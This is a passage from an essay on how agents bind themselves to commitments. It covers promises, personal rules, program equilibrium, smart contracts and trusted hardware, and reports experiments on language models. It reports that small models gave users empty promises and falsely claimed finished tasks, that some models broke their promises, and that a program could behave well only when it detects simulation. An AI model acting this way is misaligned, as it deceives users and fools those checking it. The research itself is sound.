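Even after a conversation, people may not be able to predict who will defect if the game comes as a surprise. Manson and colleagues had 105 students talk in groups of three for ten minutes before telling them that they would play a Prisoner's Dilemma. The students predicted each other's choices no better than chance. Earlier research had linked four gestures, including crossing the arms and touching the face, to untrustworthiness, but these did not predict who defected. Manson and colleagues point out that when players can discuss the game beforehand, as they could in 1993, they are trying to detect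 liars. Some of the earlier success may therefore have come from judging whether a promise was sincere, which is easier than recognising a defector during small talk.

In *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced*, Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano (2024) tested whether people can identify cooperators from photographs, in conditions close to the example above. They showed 300 people 20 faces each, told them that half of those pictured had cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and paid them for each correct judgement. People were right 50.8 per cent of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing. They recognised 53.7 per cent of cooperators and 47.9 per cent of defectors. If partners in the trust game judged agents with the same accuracy, honest agents would earn about 5.4 and dishonest ones about 6.8.

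*Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers* (2022) also found no relation between how trustworthy people were and how much others trusted them based on their faces, even with money at stake. When many studies are pooled, judgments from faces are modestly accurate overall, but less accurate for honesty and financial reciprocity than for aggressiveness or sexual unfaithfulness.

Honest people do not always benefit when others predict their behaviour correctly. In *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, Schniter and Shields (2024) asked participants to predict how players would act in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Participants who saw a photo or short video of the player did better than chance, but no better than those who knew only the player's gender. A partner who relies on gender can predict better than chance if men and women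 cooperate at different rates, but would trust an honest woman no more than a dishonest one.

Frank's envelope example is about old friends, and these experiments provide little evidence about them. In one of the pooled studies, the few players who already knew each other predicted every choice correctly, but in Sparks and colleagues' first experiment, acquaintances predicted no better than chance.

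*Emotions as strategic signals* makes another criticism, that Frank's game theory depends on Gauthier's early account of rational choice, which the paper considers discredited. It also examines how much of the theory can survive without that account. The example of guilt worth 4 does not need Gauthier's account, because an agent that feels this guilt prefers to keep its word. The theory's weaker point is its assumption that the partner can tell in advance that the agent would feel guilty.

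### Why people keep promises

A promise gives the partner something definite to judge. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested the effect of promises in *Promises and Partnership* (2006), using a game much like the trust game. If player A stayed out, both players got $5. If A joined, player B could take $14 and leave A with nothing, or accept $10 and roll a die that gave A $12 five times out of six. If A got nothing, A could not tell whether B had been selfish or the roll had been unlucky, so B did not have to worry about being found out.

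The share of B players who chose to roll was 44 per cent without messages and 67 per cent when they could first send A a written message. In the trust game, the same increase would turn the partner's expected loss of 0.6 into an expected gain of 1.7.

Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation is that people feel guilty about disappointing others, and that a promise raises what others expect. Suppose B thinks A expects a roll with probability q. A roll is worth $10 to A on average, so B thinks A is counting on $10q. If each dollar of A's disappointment feels as bad to B as losing g dollars, keeping $14 is worth 14 − 10gq to B. B rolls when that is less than the $10 from rolling, which happens when gq is above 0.4. With g at 0.5, B keeps the $14 if q is 0.5 but rolls if a promise has raised q to 0.9.

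A rival explanation is that people dislike breaking their word, whatever the other person expects. The two are hard to tell apart because making a promise also raises expectations. Christoph Vanberg separated them in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008). Pairs of players exchanged messages, and the experimenter then assigned new partners to some of the players who had a decision to make. These players could read what someone else had promised the new partner, who did not know about the switch. The new partner therefore had the same reason to expect kindness as the old one, but the promise was someone else's.

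Deciders kept their own promises roughly three times in four, but when someone else had made the promise to their partner, they treated the partner as kindly only about half the time. Expectations alone cannot explain this difference, so people seem to care about having given their word themselves. This could be a problem for firms and governments, where the person who has to keep a promise is often not the one who made it.

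Expectations may still matter once someone has made a promise. In *Promises and Expectations* (2017), Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer varied how much the recipients of promises could expect, and found that people behaved more generously when the recipient expected more. By contrast, in *Testing Guilt Aversion* (2010), Tore Ellingsen and colleagues simply told players what their partners expected, and found almost no link between expectations and generosity. The results are compatible if people feel responsible mainly for expectations they raised themselves.

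Daniel Balliet combined 45 estimates in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010) and found that communication in general had a large effect on cooperation, raising it by about one standard deviation. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. Not all of this comes from promises, since talking also lets people explain the dilemma and get to like each other. In their follow-up, *Bare Promises* (2010), Charness and Dufwenberg found that a ready-made promise was less effective than messages people wrote in their own words.

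A relationship can survive a broken promise. *Predictable and Predictive Emotions*, by Schniter and Sheremeta, examines how feelings such as guilt, shame and anger affect whether people behave well afterwards and whether others trust them again. If victims forgive easily, however, people lose less by breaking a promise, so the promise binds them less.

### If-then plans

People also make promises to themselves, but often fail to keep them. In their review, Bryan and his co-authors cite a study that followed 3,000 people who made New Year's resolutions in 2007. About half were confident that they would succeed, but only 12 per cent did. They also note that economists have little satisfactory theory of soft commitments, even though these seem to be more common than hard ones.

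The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed a more specific kind of resolution called an *implementation intention*. It has the form "if X happens, then I will do Y". Someone who has decided to exercise more might add, "If it is Monday and I am leaving the office, then I will go to the gym." The plan links a cue to a response, so that when the cue occurs she can start to act without deciding again. It imposes no penalty if she doesn't follow it.

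*The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) pooled 642 tests of such plans. The average effect ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 standard deviations, depending on the outcome. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than 61 to 75 per cent of those without one. The effect was larger when plans had the if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people were strongly motivated to reach the goal.

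Plans seem to work better for a single act than for a repeated effort. In *Using Implementation Intentions Prompts to Enhance Influenza Vaccination Rates* (2011), Katherine Milkman and colleagues asked employees to write down the date and time they would get a flu shot, which raised vaccination from about 33 to 37 per cent. But in *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions* (2018), Mariana Carrera, Heather Royer and colleagues asked gym members to choose the days and times of their visits over two weeks, and attendance did not rise, though most of the members believed that planning helped. The experiment had 877 participants, enough to rule out all but a small benefit.

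A cue can solve the problems of forgetting and failing to get started. The agent in the trust game has a different problem, because it remembers its promise but prefers the 13. Plans could do more for Verbeek's office worker, who wants to go home but expects his friends to call him into the bar. Some of the plans that Sheeran and colleagues reviewed were for ignoring a distraction, and he could similarly plan to keep walking if he hears his name.

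### Personal rules

In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), the psychiatrist George Ainslie gives a different account of willpower, in which people resist temptation by treating each choice as a precedent for similar choices later. If a dieter eats the cake today, she has less reason to believe she will refuse it tomorrow. She therefore risks losing confidence in the whole diet, which may be worth much more to her than one piece of cake.

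Grouping choices this way works because of present bias. In the earlier choice between 6 now and 10 tomorrow, a woman with a β of 0.5 compares 6 with 5 and gives in. Suppose she will face n more such choices and expects to make them all as she makes this one. Seen from today, each later choice is worth 3 if she gives in and 5 if she waits. Giving in is therefore worth 6 + 3n in total, and waiting is worth 5 + 5n. With even one later choice, she waits, because waiting is worth 10 and giving in is worth 9.

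The precedent can give her a reason to wait even if it only partly determines her later choices. If giving in today lowers her chance of waiting at each of n later choices by r, she loses an expected 2rn from those choices and gains 1 from this one. With ten later choices, she waits if she thinks a lapse would lower each later chance by more than 5 percentage points.

In *Making Choices in Anticipation of Similar Future Choices Can Increase Self-Control* (2001), Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello found that students were more willing to wait for larger rewards when they chose for a whole series at once. Merely suggesting to them that today's choice indicated how they would choose later had a smaller effect.

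A personal rule fails when a person can persuade herself that today is an exception, because r is then zero and she is back to comparing 6 with 5. *Precommitments* gives the example of two women who object to paying for factory farming but not to eating meat itself. Mary judges each meal separately, and each time she allows herself meat, she sets a precedent for allowing more. Jane eats no animal products. She turns down some food that would do no harm, such as a friend's leftover steak, but she can always tell whether she is breaking her rule.

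Ainslie also warned that rules can have harmful side effects. A person who treats every lapse as a precedent may become rigid, or may give up entirely after one failure because she no longer trusts herself. Gauthier's emergencies are also a problem, because any exception wide enough to cover them gives her room to argue, when she is tempted, that the exception applies.

### How long each mechanism takes to acquire

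| Mechanism | Time to install | Does it cover a choice nobody foresaw? | Who can see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | A moment | Only if its wording is broad enough | The person who receives it |
| If-then plan | A few minutes, once the agent can name the cue | No | Usually only the agent |
| Personal rule | A moment to adopt, longer to believe in | Yes, if the case clearly falls under the rule | Mainly the agent |
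| Habit | Weeks or months | Only in familiar situations | People who know the agent well |
| Proneness to guilt | Years, much of it in childhood | Often | Others, but not reliably |

A personal rule gets stronger the longer an agent keeps it, because she has more confidence in herself to lose by breaking it. When she first adopts the rule, she has no record of keeping it, and if she has broken past resolutions, she has reason to expect to break this one too.

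Habits take longer to form. In *How Are Habits Formed* (2010), Phillippa Lally and colleagues asked volunteers to repeat a simple daily act, such as drinking water with lunch. The act took a median of 66 days to become close to automatic, with estimates for individuals ranging from 18 to 254 days.

There is less evidence on moral dispositions, but it suggests that upbringing matters. Fabian Kosse and colleagues, in *The Formation of Prosociality* (2020), randomly assigned mentors to primary school children for a year. The mentored children became more prosocial (more inclined to help and trust people) than the others, and still were two years later.

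It is less clear whether adults' dispositions change as readily. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) investigated whether exposure to economists' model of self-interest makes people behave more selfishly. They found that economics students defected more often than other students, but part of the difference may have existed before the students enrolled.

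A disposition can form before anyone foresees the choice it will govern. Parfit's hitchhiker has no time to become honest in the desert, but if he grew up to feel guilty about breaking promises, he does not need to have imagined the driver or the $1,000. An if-then plan would require him to have foreseen the situation. He might have made one for a flat tyre, but he is unlikely to have made one for paying a stranger who can tell from his face whether he will keep his word.

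His promise to the driver can bind him in a moment because he is already disposed to keep his word. A man who feels nothing when he breaks his word can make the same promise just as quickly, but it will not bind him.

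## Can software and enforceable contracts bind an agent?

An agent can bind itself by handing its choice over to a program that carries out the commitment, as long as the agent cannot take the choice back. A programmer can write such a program in an afternoon, and anyone who has the code can check what it does. A person may need years to become trustworthy, and strangers can barely tell whether she is.

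In the trust game, an agent can bind itself by leaving the decision to a one-line program that always cooperates. The partner reads the code and goes ahead with the deal. The Prisoner's Dilemma is harder, because a program that always cooperates lets the other player defect without penalty. Each player needs a program that cooperates only if the other player's program will.

### Programs that read each other

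Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the other's source code and then returns "cooperate" or "defect". The two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

Suppose two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If the players choose their moves directly, each earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. Now suppose each player instead submits a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither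 gains by switching.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces this program, which cooperates only with copies of itself, to R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that, beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma, conditional programs can make any feasible outcome stable if it gives each player at least what that player could secure alone. Without such programs, players usually have to play the game repeatedly to achieve this.

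The copy-only program is fragile because it compares text. If one player renames a variable or adds a comment, both programs defect even though they still follow the same rule. Players must therefore agree on the exact text beforehand. Comparing what the programs do would help, but no general procedure can determine what an arbitrary program will do.

### Cooperating after finding a proof

Mihaly Barasz and colleagues proposed a sturdier design in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The wording of the other program's code does not matter. A defector cannot exploit FairBot, because a sound proof system never proves that a defecting program will cooperate.

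The outcome is less obvious when FairBot meets another FairBot. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) explains why one might expect them to defect. Each cooperates only after finding a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither has any code that lets it go first, so it seems that both searches must reach their limit and fail.

In fact both cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem is about formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If such a system can prove the sentence "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S itself. The argument then runs as follows:

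1. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. Suppose S is provable. Then each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so each will cooperate, and S is true.
3. Step 2 relies only on the two programs' code, so the formal system can prove it. In other words, the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove S.
5. Both searches therefore find a proof, and both FairBots cooperate.

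Neither program has to go first, because a single proof covers both.

The argument assumes an unlimited search, which no real computer can run. Critch showed that it also works for programs that stop after checking proofs up to a certain length, provided that length is large enough. A limited search can miss a proof, and FairBot then defects against a program that would have cooperated. Both players lose the benefits of cooperation, but the other program still cannot exploit FairBot.

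FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it, but two PrudentBots still cooperate with each other.

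### Cooperating after a simulation

A program could also simulate the other player's program and copy its move. But if both players submit such a program, each simulates the other endlessly and neither reaches a decision. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) solves this with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε without running a simulation, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move.

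When two of these programs meet, every simulated program also has a probability ε of ending the chain by cooperating. The program that simulated it then cooperates too, as does every earlier program in the chain, so both players cooperate. The average chain contains 1/ε runs, or 10 if ε is 0.1.

A player who always defects against this program gets 3 when it cooperates outright and 1 when it simulates the defection and copies it. The average is

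3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε.

A player who always cooperates gets 2, which is more than the 1 + 2ε from always defecting as long as ε is below one half. Under the same condition, cooperating only some of the time is also worse than always cooperating, because a program that cooperates with probability p gets 1 + 2ε + p(1 − 2ε) on average, which rises with p. The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. It is two thirds for the payoffs in Oesterheld's 2022 note, which are 4, 3, 1 and 0.

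A smaller ε protects the program better but makes it slower. With ε at 0.1, an unconditional defector gets 1.2 and the simulating program gets 0.9, so the program loses little. The average chain has 10 runs. With ε at 0.01, the defector gets only 1.02, but the average chain has 100 runs.

The incentive also depends on the simulated program acting exactly as the real one does. If a program could detect that it was being simulated, it could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

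Adding players makes the simulations harder to finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that if a program simulates two others, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is below one half, this average is more than one, so the simulations can multiply without end.

Two players can cooperate even if they choose different designs. Oesterheld proved that FairBot and the simulating program cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the simulating program will, and the simulating program cooperates whenever FairBot does, either outright or by copying it. So if the simulating program's cooperation is provable, FairBot cooperates, and the simulating program does too. Löb's theorem again shows that the simulating program's cooperation is therefore provable, so both programs cooperate.

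The simulating program cooperates with probability ε even against an unconditional defector, so PrudentBot will cooperate with it only if PrudentBot accepts proof that the program defects against that opponent with probability 1 − ε, rather than with certainty. The copy-only program and all these other designs defect against each other.

Readable programs make cooperation possible but do not guarantee it, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Neither player can get a payoff above 1 if only that player switches programs.

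### Deposits in smart contracts

An agent that will not give up control of its choice can put up money instead. A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. It can hold money and pay it out under conditions written in its code, and normally neither party can alter the contract once it is running.

In the trust game, the agent could deposit 4 before the partner decides. The contract returns the deposit if the agent keeps its word and pays it to the partner if the agent defects. The deposit works like a fine of 4, except that the contract already holds the money, so the partner need not worry whether the agent can pay.

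A smart contract can check only what the ledger records, such as whether a payment arrived by a certain date. If the partner delivers goods before the agent pays, the contract can check the payment but not the delivery, so the agent could refuse to pay and claim that the goods never came. To settle such a dispute, the parties need an *oracle*, a person or service that reports outside facts to the contract.

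Like any penalty, the deposit must be larger if the oracle sometimes makes mistakes. An agent that has defected might also bribe the oracle, since it would pay up to 4 for a false report that saves its deposit.

A second contract can defeat the first without changing it. Suppose a competitor of the partner sets up a contract that pays the agent 2 if it defects. Defecting is now worth 13 − 4 + 2 = 11, so the agent defects and forfeits its deposit. The competitor can make this offer after the partner has delivered the goods. A deposit of D prevents defection if the outside payment is below D − 3, so a deposit of 10 would work against any offer below 7. An honest agent gets its deposit back, so a larger one costs it only the use of the money. As with the fine, a forfeited deposit should go to the partner, because a stranger could agree to return most of it to the agent.

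Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2005) that payments players commit to unilaterally will not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues note in *CoopEval* (2026). Later designs have therefore had players commit to payments in small steps, or made contracts take effect only once the players accept them.

### Proving which program is running

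A partner learns little from reading an agent's program if the agent can replace it afterwards. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, list this among the difficulties for program equilibrium and describe hardware that can address it. A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed-off part of a computer chip. The machine's owner and operating system cannot read the data or change the code of programs running inside it.

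The chip can also show outsiders which program it is running, which engineers call *remote attestation*. It computes a short fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that only genuine chips hold. The partner compares this fingerprint with that of the code it has inspected. If the owner has changed even one line, the fingerprints will not match.

The sealed program must also control whatever the commitment is about. Otherwise, an owner could show the partner a sealed program that would keep the commitment while a different program handles the money. If the sealed program alone holds the key to the account, the owner cannot bypass it. The owner can still switch off the machine, so a safe design would release the money to the partner if the program stops responding.

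This hardware is already practical for AI systems. Schlegel and Sun cite measurements showing that it slows Nvidia's Hopper chips by less than 7 per cent. But researchers have extracted secrets from such environments through side channels, for instance by timing how a program uses the chip's memory. An attacker who obtained the signing key could also fake the attestation.

Schlegel and Sun are mainly interested in committing to forget, a kind of binding that people cannot achieve. In one example, which they credit to Wei Dai, a shop sells the same item to the same customer on two days. The item is worth the same to the customer on both days, and the shop knows only that this value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the shop remembers a purchase, it will raise the price the next day. The customer foresees this and is more reluctant to buy on the first day.

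In equilibrium, a shop that remembers its customers charges 0.3 on the first day. Customers who value the item at 0.6 or more buy it, and they pay 0.6 on the second day. The shop charges the others 0.3 again on the second day, and those who value the item at 0.3 or more buy it. The shop's expected revenue is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45. A shop that is certain to forget its customers charges 0.5 and sells to half of them each day, so its expected revenue is 0.5.

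Before the first sale, the shop must commit to forgetting the customer, and the customer must know about the commitment. If he expects the shop to remember him, he holds back from buying, and forgetting him afterwards does not recover the lost sale. A human shopkeeper could not prove that she had forgotten, and an ordinary program might keep a hidden copy of the record. With a sealed program, the shop can show in advance that the code deletes the record.

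Someone selling a secret faces a similar problem. A buyer wants to inspect the secret before paying, but once he has seen it he no longer needs to buy it. He could instead send a sealed program to inspect it, with code that deletes the secret unless he pays.

### Do language models use mediators and contracts?

The theory assumes that players work out their best strategy without error. Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can use such mechanisms in practice. They told six models to maximise their own points in four games in which defecting is tempting, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a form of the trust game. Each model played against itself and every other model, and together they made more than 50,000 decisions.

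The researchers compared playing without any mechanism with four ways to support cooperation. Under *repetition*, the same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round. Under *reputation*, they meet new partners and can see how these behaved before. Neither involves binding anyone. The other two do:

- A *mediator* plays for everyone who delegates to it, under a plan that all the players know. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it can cooperate if both delegate and defect if only one does. A player who delegates then gets 2 if the other delegates too, and does no worse than by defecting if the other defects.
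- A *contract* makes players pay each other depending on what they do. If a defector has to pay the other player 2, defecting against a cooperator yields 3 − 2 = 1, while cooperating yields 2.

Each model designed and proposed a mediator or contract, then the models voted on the proposals and played under the winner. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation they achieved. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which the models that scored best became more common.

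| Mechanism | Share of the gain | After the best scorers spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the history of earlier partners | 23% | Not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own history only | 32% | Not measured |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, every mechanism in the table except the simpler form of reputation can support full cooperation among players who anticipate each other's moves at every stage. The differences must therefore come largely from how well the models used the mechanisms. With no mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, while GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most games. GPT-4o also failed often to delegate to a good mediator.

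Contracts did best partly because a group often needed only one well-designed proposal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81 per cent of the contracts that models proposed made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did. The models did worse in the trust game. Newer models from the same developers may do better.

Merely telling models about a contract has much less effect. For *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,535 scenarios about high-stakes AI risks, each with the structure of a simple game, and tested six models on them. With no cooperation mechanism in the prompt, the models chose the best outcome for everyone in 62 per cent of cases on average. Adding a description of a mediator raised this by 31 percentage points, but describing a binding contract raised it by only 3.

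The contracts did harm in games of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other, each wants the other to swerve, and they crash if neither does. Many models went straight ahead after reading that the other driver would swerve, and the crash rate rose from 6 to 38 per cent. The models had only a description of a contract and were free to break it. A contract that forced both drivers to swerve would have prevented these crashes.

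### Contracts in code and in plain language

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the form of a contract matters. Its test, CT-Bench, is a two-player board game. A player must give up a chip of the matching colour to enter a red or blue square, but one player starts with red chips and the other with blue. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left over. A player who does not reach it scores nothing.

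Players could promise to pay for each other's moves later, but nothing forced them to. On average, models failed to keep 32 per cent of these promises when they fell due, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B.

In some games, the players could also negotiate a contract before they moved. In one version, a separate model turned their agreement into structured data listing who would pay for which squares, and both players had to approve it. The game then transferred the chips automatically, and a player who could not pay scored zero. In another version, in plain language, the contract was the players' conversation. Before each move, the model read the conversation and decided whether the agreement covered that move.

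Six models each played against a copy of themselves on 20 boards where neither player could reach the goal alone. Both players finished in 61 per cent of games without a contract, 79 per cent with a contract written in code, and 46 per cent with a vaguer contract in plain language.

Plain-language contracts and contracts in code each covered about 2.6 squares per game. The players needed four chips from each other in total, so they had to arrange further trades. They proposed 3.0 trades per game under contracts in code but only 1.4 under plain-language contracts. When they refused to trade under a plain-language contract, they cited the contract as a reason 94 per cent of the time, even though it did not cover everything they needed. Under contracts in code, they cited the contract in 74 per cent of refusals.

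On boards where one player could reach the goal alone, contracts in code raised the weaker player's score by 68 per cent but did not significantly raise the stronger player's. Stronger players might therefore refuse to sign if they were better informed.

Most models played each board only once with each kind of contract, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The game also suits code unusually well because the players know every square in advance. Code would be harder to write for a deal where something unforeseen might happen.

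### Promises without the means to keep them

A contract can bind an agent only to something it is able to do. A chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it cannot keep the promise "I'll remind you tomorrow." *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or software could carry it out. The hitchhiker's promise would be empty if he offered the driver $1,000 but had no money in the city.

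Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and other later actions. They varied whether the models had tools such as a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass requests to human staff. When four small open models had no tools and no information about their own limits, 45.9 per cent of their replies failed. Most of these failures were promises the models had no means to keep, and the rest were false claims to have already done the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4 per cent of cases, though the researchers also used it to judge the replies, including its own.

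The automatic judging was somewhat too strict, but after allowing for the false alarms that human checkers found, the researchers still put the small models' failure rate at 31.5 per cent or more.

Giving the small models a scheduler reduced failures to 14.8 per cent, but they sometimes promised a reminder without setting one. The researchers tried three remedies:

| Remedy | Change in failures without tools | Change in failures with a scheduler | Change in wrongly refused requests with a scheduler |
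|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model what it can do between messages | −20.9 points | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instructing it to use the right tool or decline | −40.6 points | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Checking each reply and rewriting bad ones | −42.5 points | −12.5 | +0.8 |

None of the remedies reliably made models use the scheduler. Rewriting a reply removes the false promise, but the user still has no reminder.

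A partner usually learns that an agent has broken a promise only after relying on that promise. The partner can detect an empty promise earlier, because the agent's tools already determine whether it can keep the promise. The partner would only need to ask for evidence that the agent has, for example, scheduled a promised reminder or set aside promised money.

### When the owner installs the commitment

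A software agent's designer or owner can install the commitment mechanism before the agent meets any partner. The agent therefore does not have to foresee its own temptation or want to be bound, and it has no chance to put off the commitment. For example, the owner of an agent that will play the trust game could give it a program with no code for defecting.

The owner then has the same incentive to defect that the agent had. The program earns the owner 10 if the partner trusts it, but once the partner has delivered the goods, the owner would get 13 by replacing it with one that defects. Tewolde and colleagues raise a similar concern about making models cooperative through prompts or further training. Both methods depend on users or developers choosing to apply them, and in games like these a selfish owner does better with an agent that defects.

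The partner therefore has to verify that the honest program is the one running. Remote attestation can show this, but it identifies the program without showing what it will do. A language model is a huge set of numbers that neither a person nor another program can read directly. Lin and colleagues propose having agents express their strategies as ordinary source code, which a language model interprets for the other side. This worked in several simple coordination games and a food-gathering game, but a language model's reading of code is a judgement that, unlike a proof, can be wrong.

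Two agents may also defect against each other when they know they run the same model. The copy-only program cooperates with its copy because its code makes it cooperate when the two programs match. A language model has no such rule, and most of the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected even against copies of themselves when they had no cooperation mechanism.

CT-Bench suggests a more practical arrangement, in which a language model negotiates the deal and a short piece of code carries it out. The partner then needs to understand only the code, and the model cannot withhold a payment that the code makes automatically. The partner must also find out who can update the code, because an owner who can replace it after the partner has checked it can still defect.

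## Is it too late to bind once the agent has been predicted?

The owner of a software agent can install a commitment before anyone examines the agent. But people usually have to bind themselves, and by the time they think of it, someone may already have predicted what they will do. If so, whether binding is still worthwhile depends on the decision theory they use to decide whether to bind.

### Two theories with different deadlines

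In Newcomb's Problem, the predictor puts $1 million in the opaque box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave the other, which holds $1,000. Under both CDT and EDT, an agent should bind itself to taking one box if it can do so before the prediction. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls this uncontroversial. On his account, binding turns the agent's later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. Schwarz can therefore hold that a rational agent might end up taking one box, even though nobody could rationally decide to do so.

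After the prediction, a CDT agent regards the contents of the opaque box as fixed, so it sees binding only as a loss of $1,000. An EDT agent still treats binding as evidence that the box is full, so it is willing to bind until it learns what the box holds.

A version with two transparent boxes shows the difference. The predictor puts the million in the second box only if it expects the agent to take just that box on seeing it full. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) works out the payoffs for a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time. Under either theory, an unbound agent takes both boxes whatever it sees. It can expect $11,000, which is the sure $1,000 plus a 1 per cent chance of the million from a wrong prediction. If it binds itself in advance to take only the second box when that box is full, it can expect $990,010. The last $10 comes from the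 1 per cent of cases where the second box is empty and the agent is free to take the $1,000.

| When the agent gets the chance to bind itself | Does CDT favour binding? | Does EDT favour binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | Yes | Yes |
| After the prediction, before the agent sees the boxes | No | Yes |
| After the agent sees the boxes | No | No |

EDT agents can be too late to bind themselves in cases where CDT agents don't need to. Meacham discusses an example from Frank Arntzenius in which an agent bets on ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win that bet.

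A CDT agent ignores this news, because its bet cannot affect the game. It backs the Yankees every time and can expect to finish $7 ahead. An EDT agent always backs the Red Sox, because it would rather win $2 than $1 if it hears it will win, and would rather lose $1 than $2 if it hears it will lose. It can expect to finish $7 down. It could avoid this loss by binding itself to back the Yankees, but only before it hears from the predictor.

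### When the prediction may still be to come

An agent may not know whether it has missed the deadline. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent thinks there is a chance q that the prediction is still to come. If it is, binding raises the agent's payoff from $1,000 to $1 million, a gain of $999,000. If the prediction is over, binding costs $1,000. A CDT agent should therefore bind itself if

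999,000q > 1,000(1 − q),

which means that q must be above one in a thousand. If the predictor is right with probability a, the threshold rises to 0.001/(2a − 1). That is one in 500 for a predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time, and one in 100 for one that is right 55 per cent of the time.

The trust game has a much higher threshold, because the temptation is larger relative to what the agent gains from trust. By installing a fine, the agent gains 10 if the partner has yet to decide and loses 3 if the partner has already trusted it. If these are the only possibilities, the agent should install the fine when 10q is greater than 3(1 − q), which means q is above 3/13, or about 23 per cent. If the partner may also have already refused, the threshold is lower, because the fine makes no difference after a refusal.

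Even an agent that is standing in front of the boxes may have reason to doubt that the prediction is over. The predictor might work by simulating the agent, and a good simulation would not know that it was one. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, show how this could lead a CDT agent to take one box. If the agent is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, which makes taking one box worth $1 million more. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. When it thinks the two are equally likely, taking one box is better by

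0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500.

The agent could think a simulation is much less likely than that. A chance of just over one in 1,001 would be enough, as long as the simulated agent cares how much the real one receives.

The same reasoning can work for a less accurate predictor. Cooper and her co-authors model a predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time as one that tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the box at random, and on tails, it simulates the agent and acts on the result. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent facing the boxes should put its chance of being the simulation at a quarter or a third, but either is far more than it needs.

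This does not help CDT agents in every case. Cooper and colleagues find problems in which a tiny change in the agent's policy abruptly changes the predictor's behaviour, and in some of these no reasonable belief about being a simulation would lead a CDT agent to the best policy. A predictor may also predict without simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with any process that reliably matches its choice, but that is a stronger claim than that it cannot tell itself apart from an exact copy.

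### Predictions made before birth

Meacham imagines a predictor that makes its prediction before the agent is born. A CDT agent that is certain of this never has a reason to bind itself, because nothing it does can affect what is in the box. It takes both boxes and gets $1,000, even if it has always been able to bind itself. Cooper and colleagues give a similar example in which the predictor examines the agent's DNA at birth. At any point after that, CDT still recommends taking both boxes.

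The agent's certainty matters here. It would bind itself if it thought there was more than one chance in a thousand that a perfect predictor would check again and revise the contents, so even one chance in 500 would be enough.

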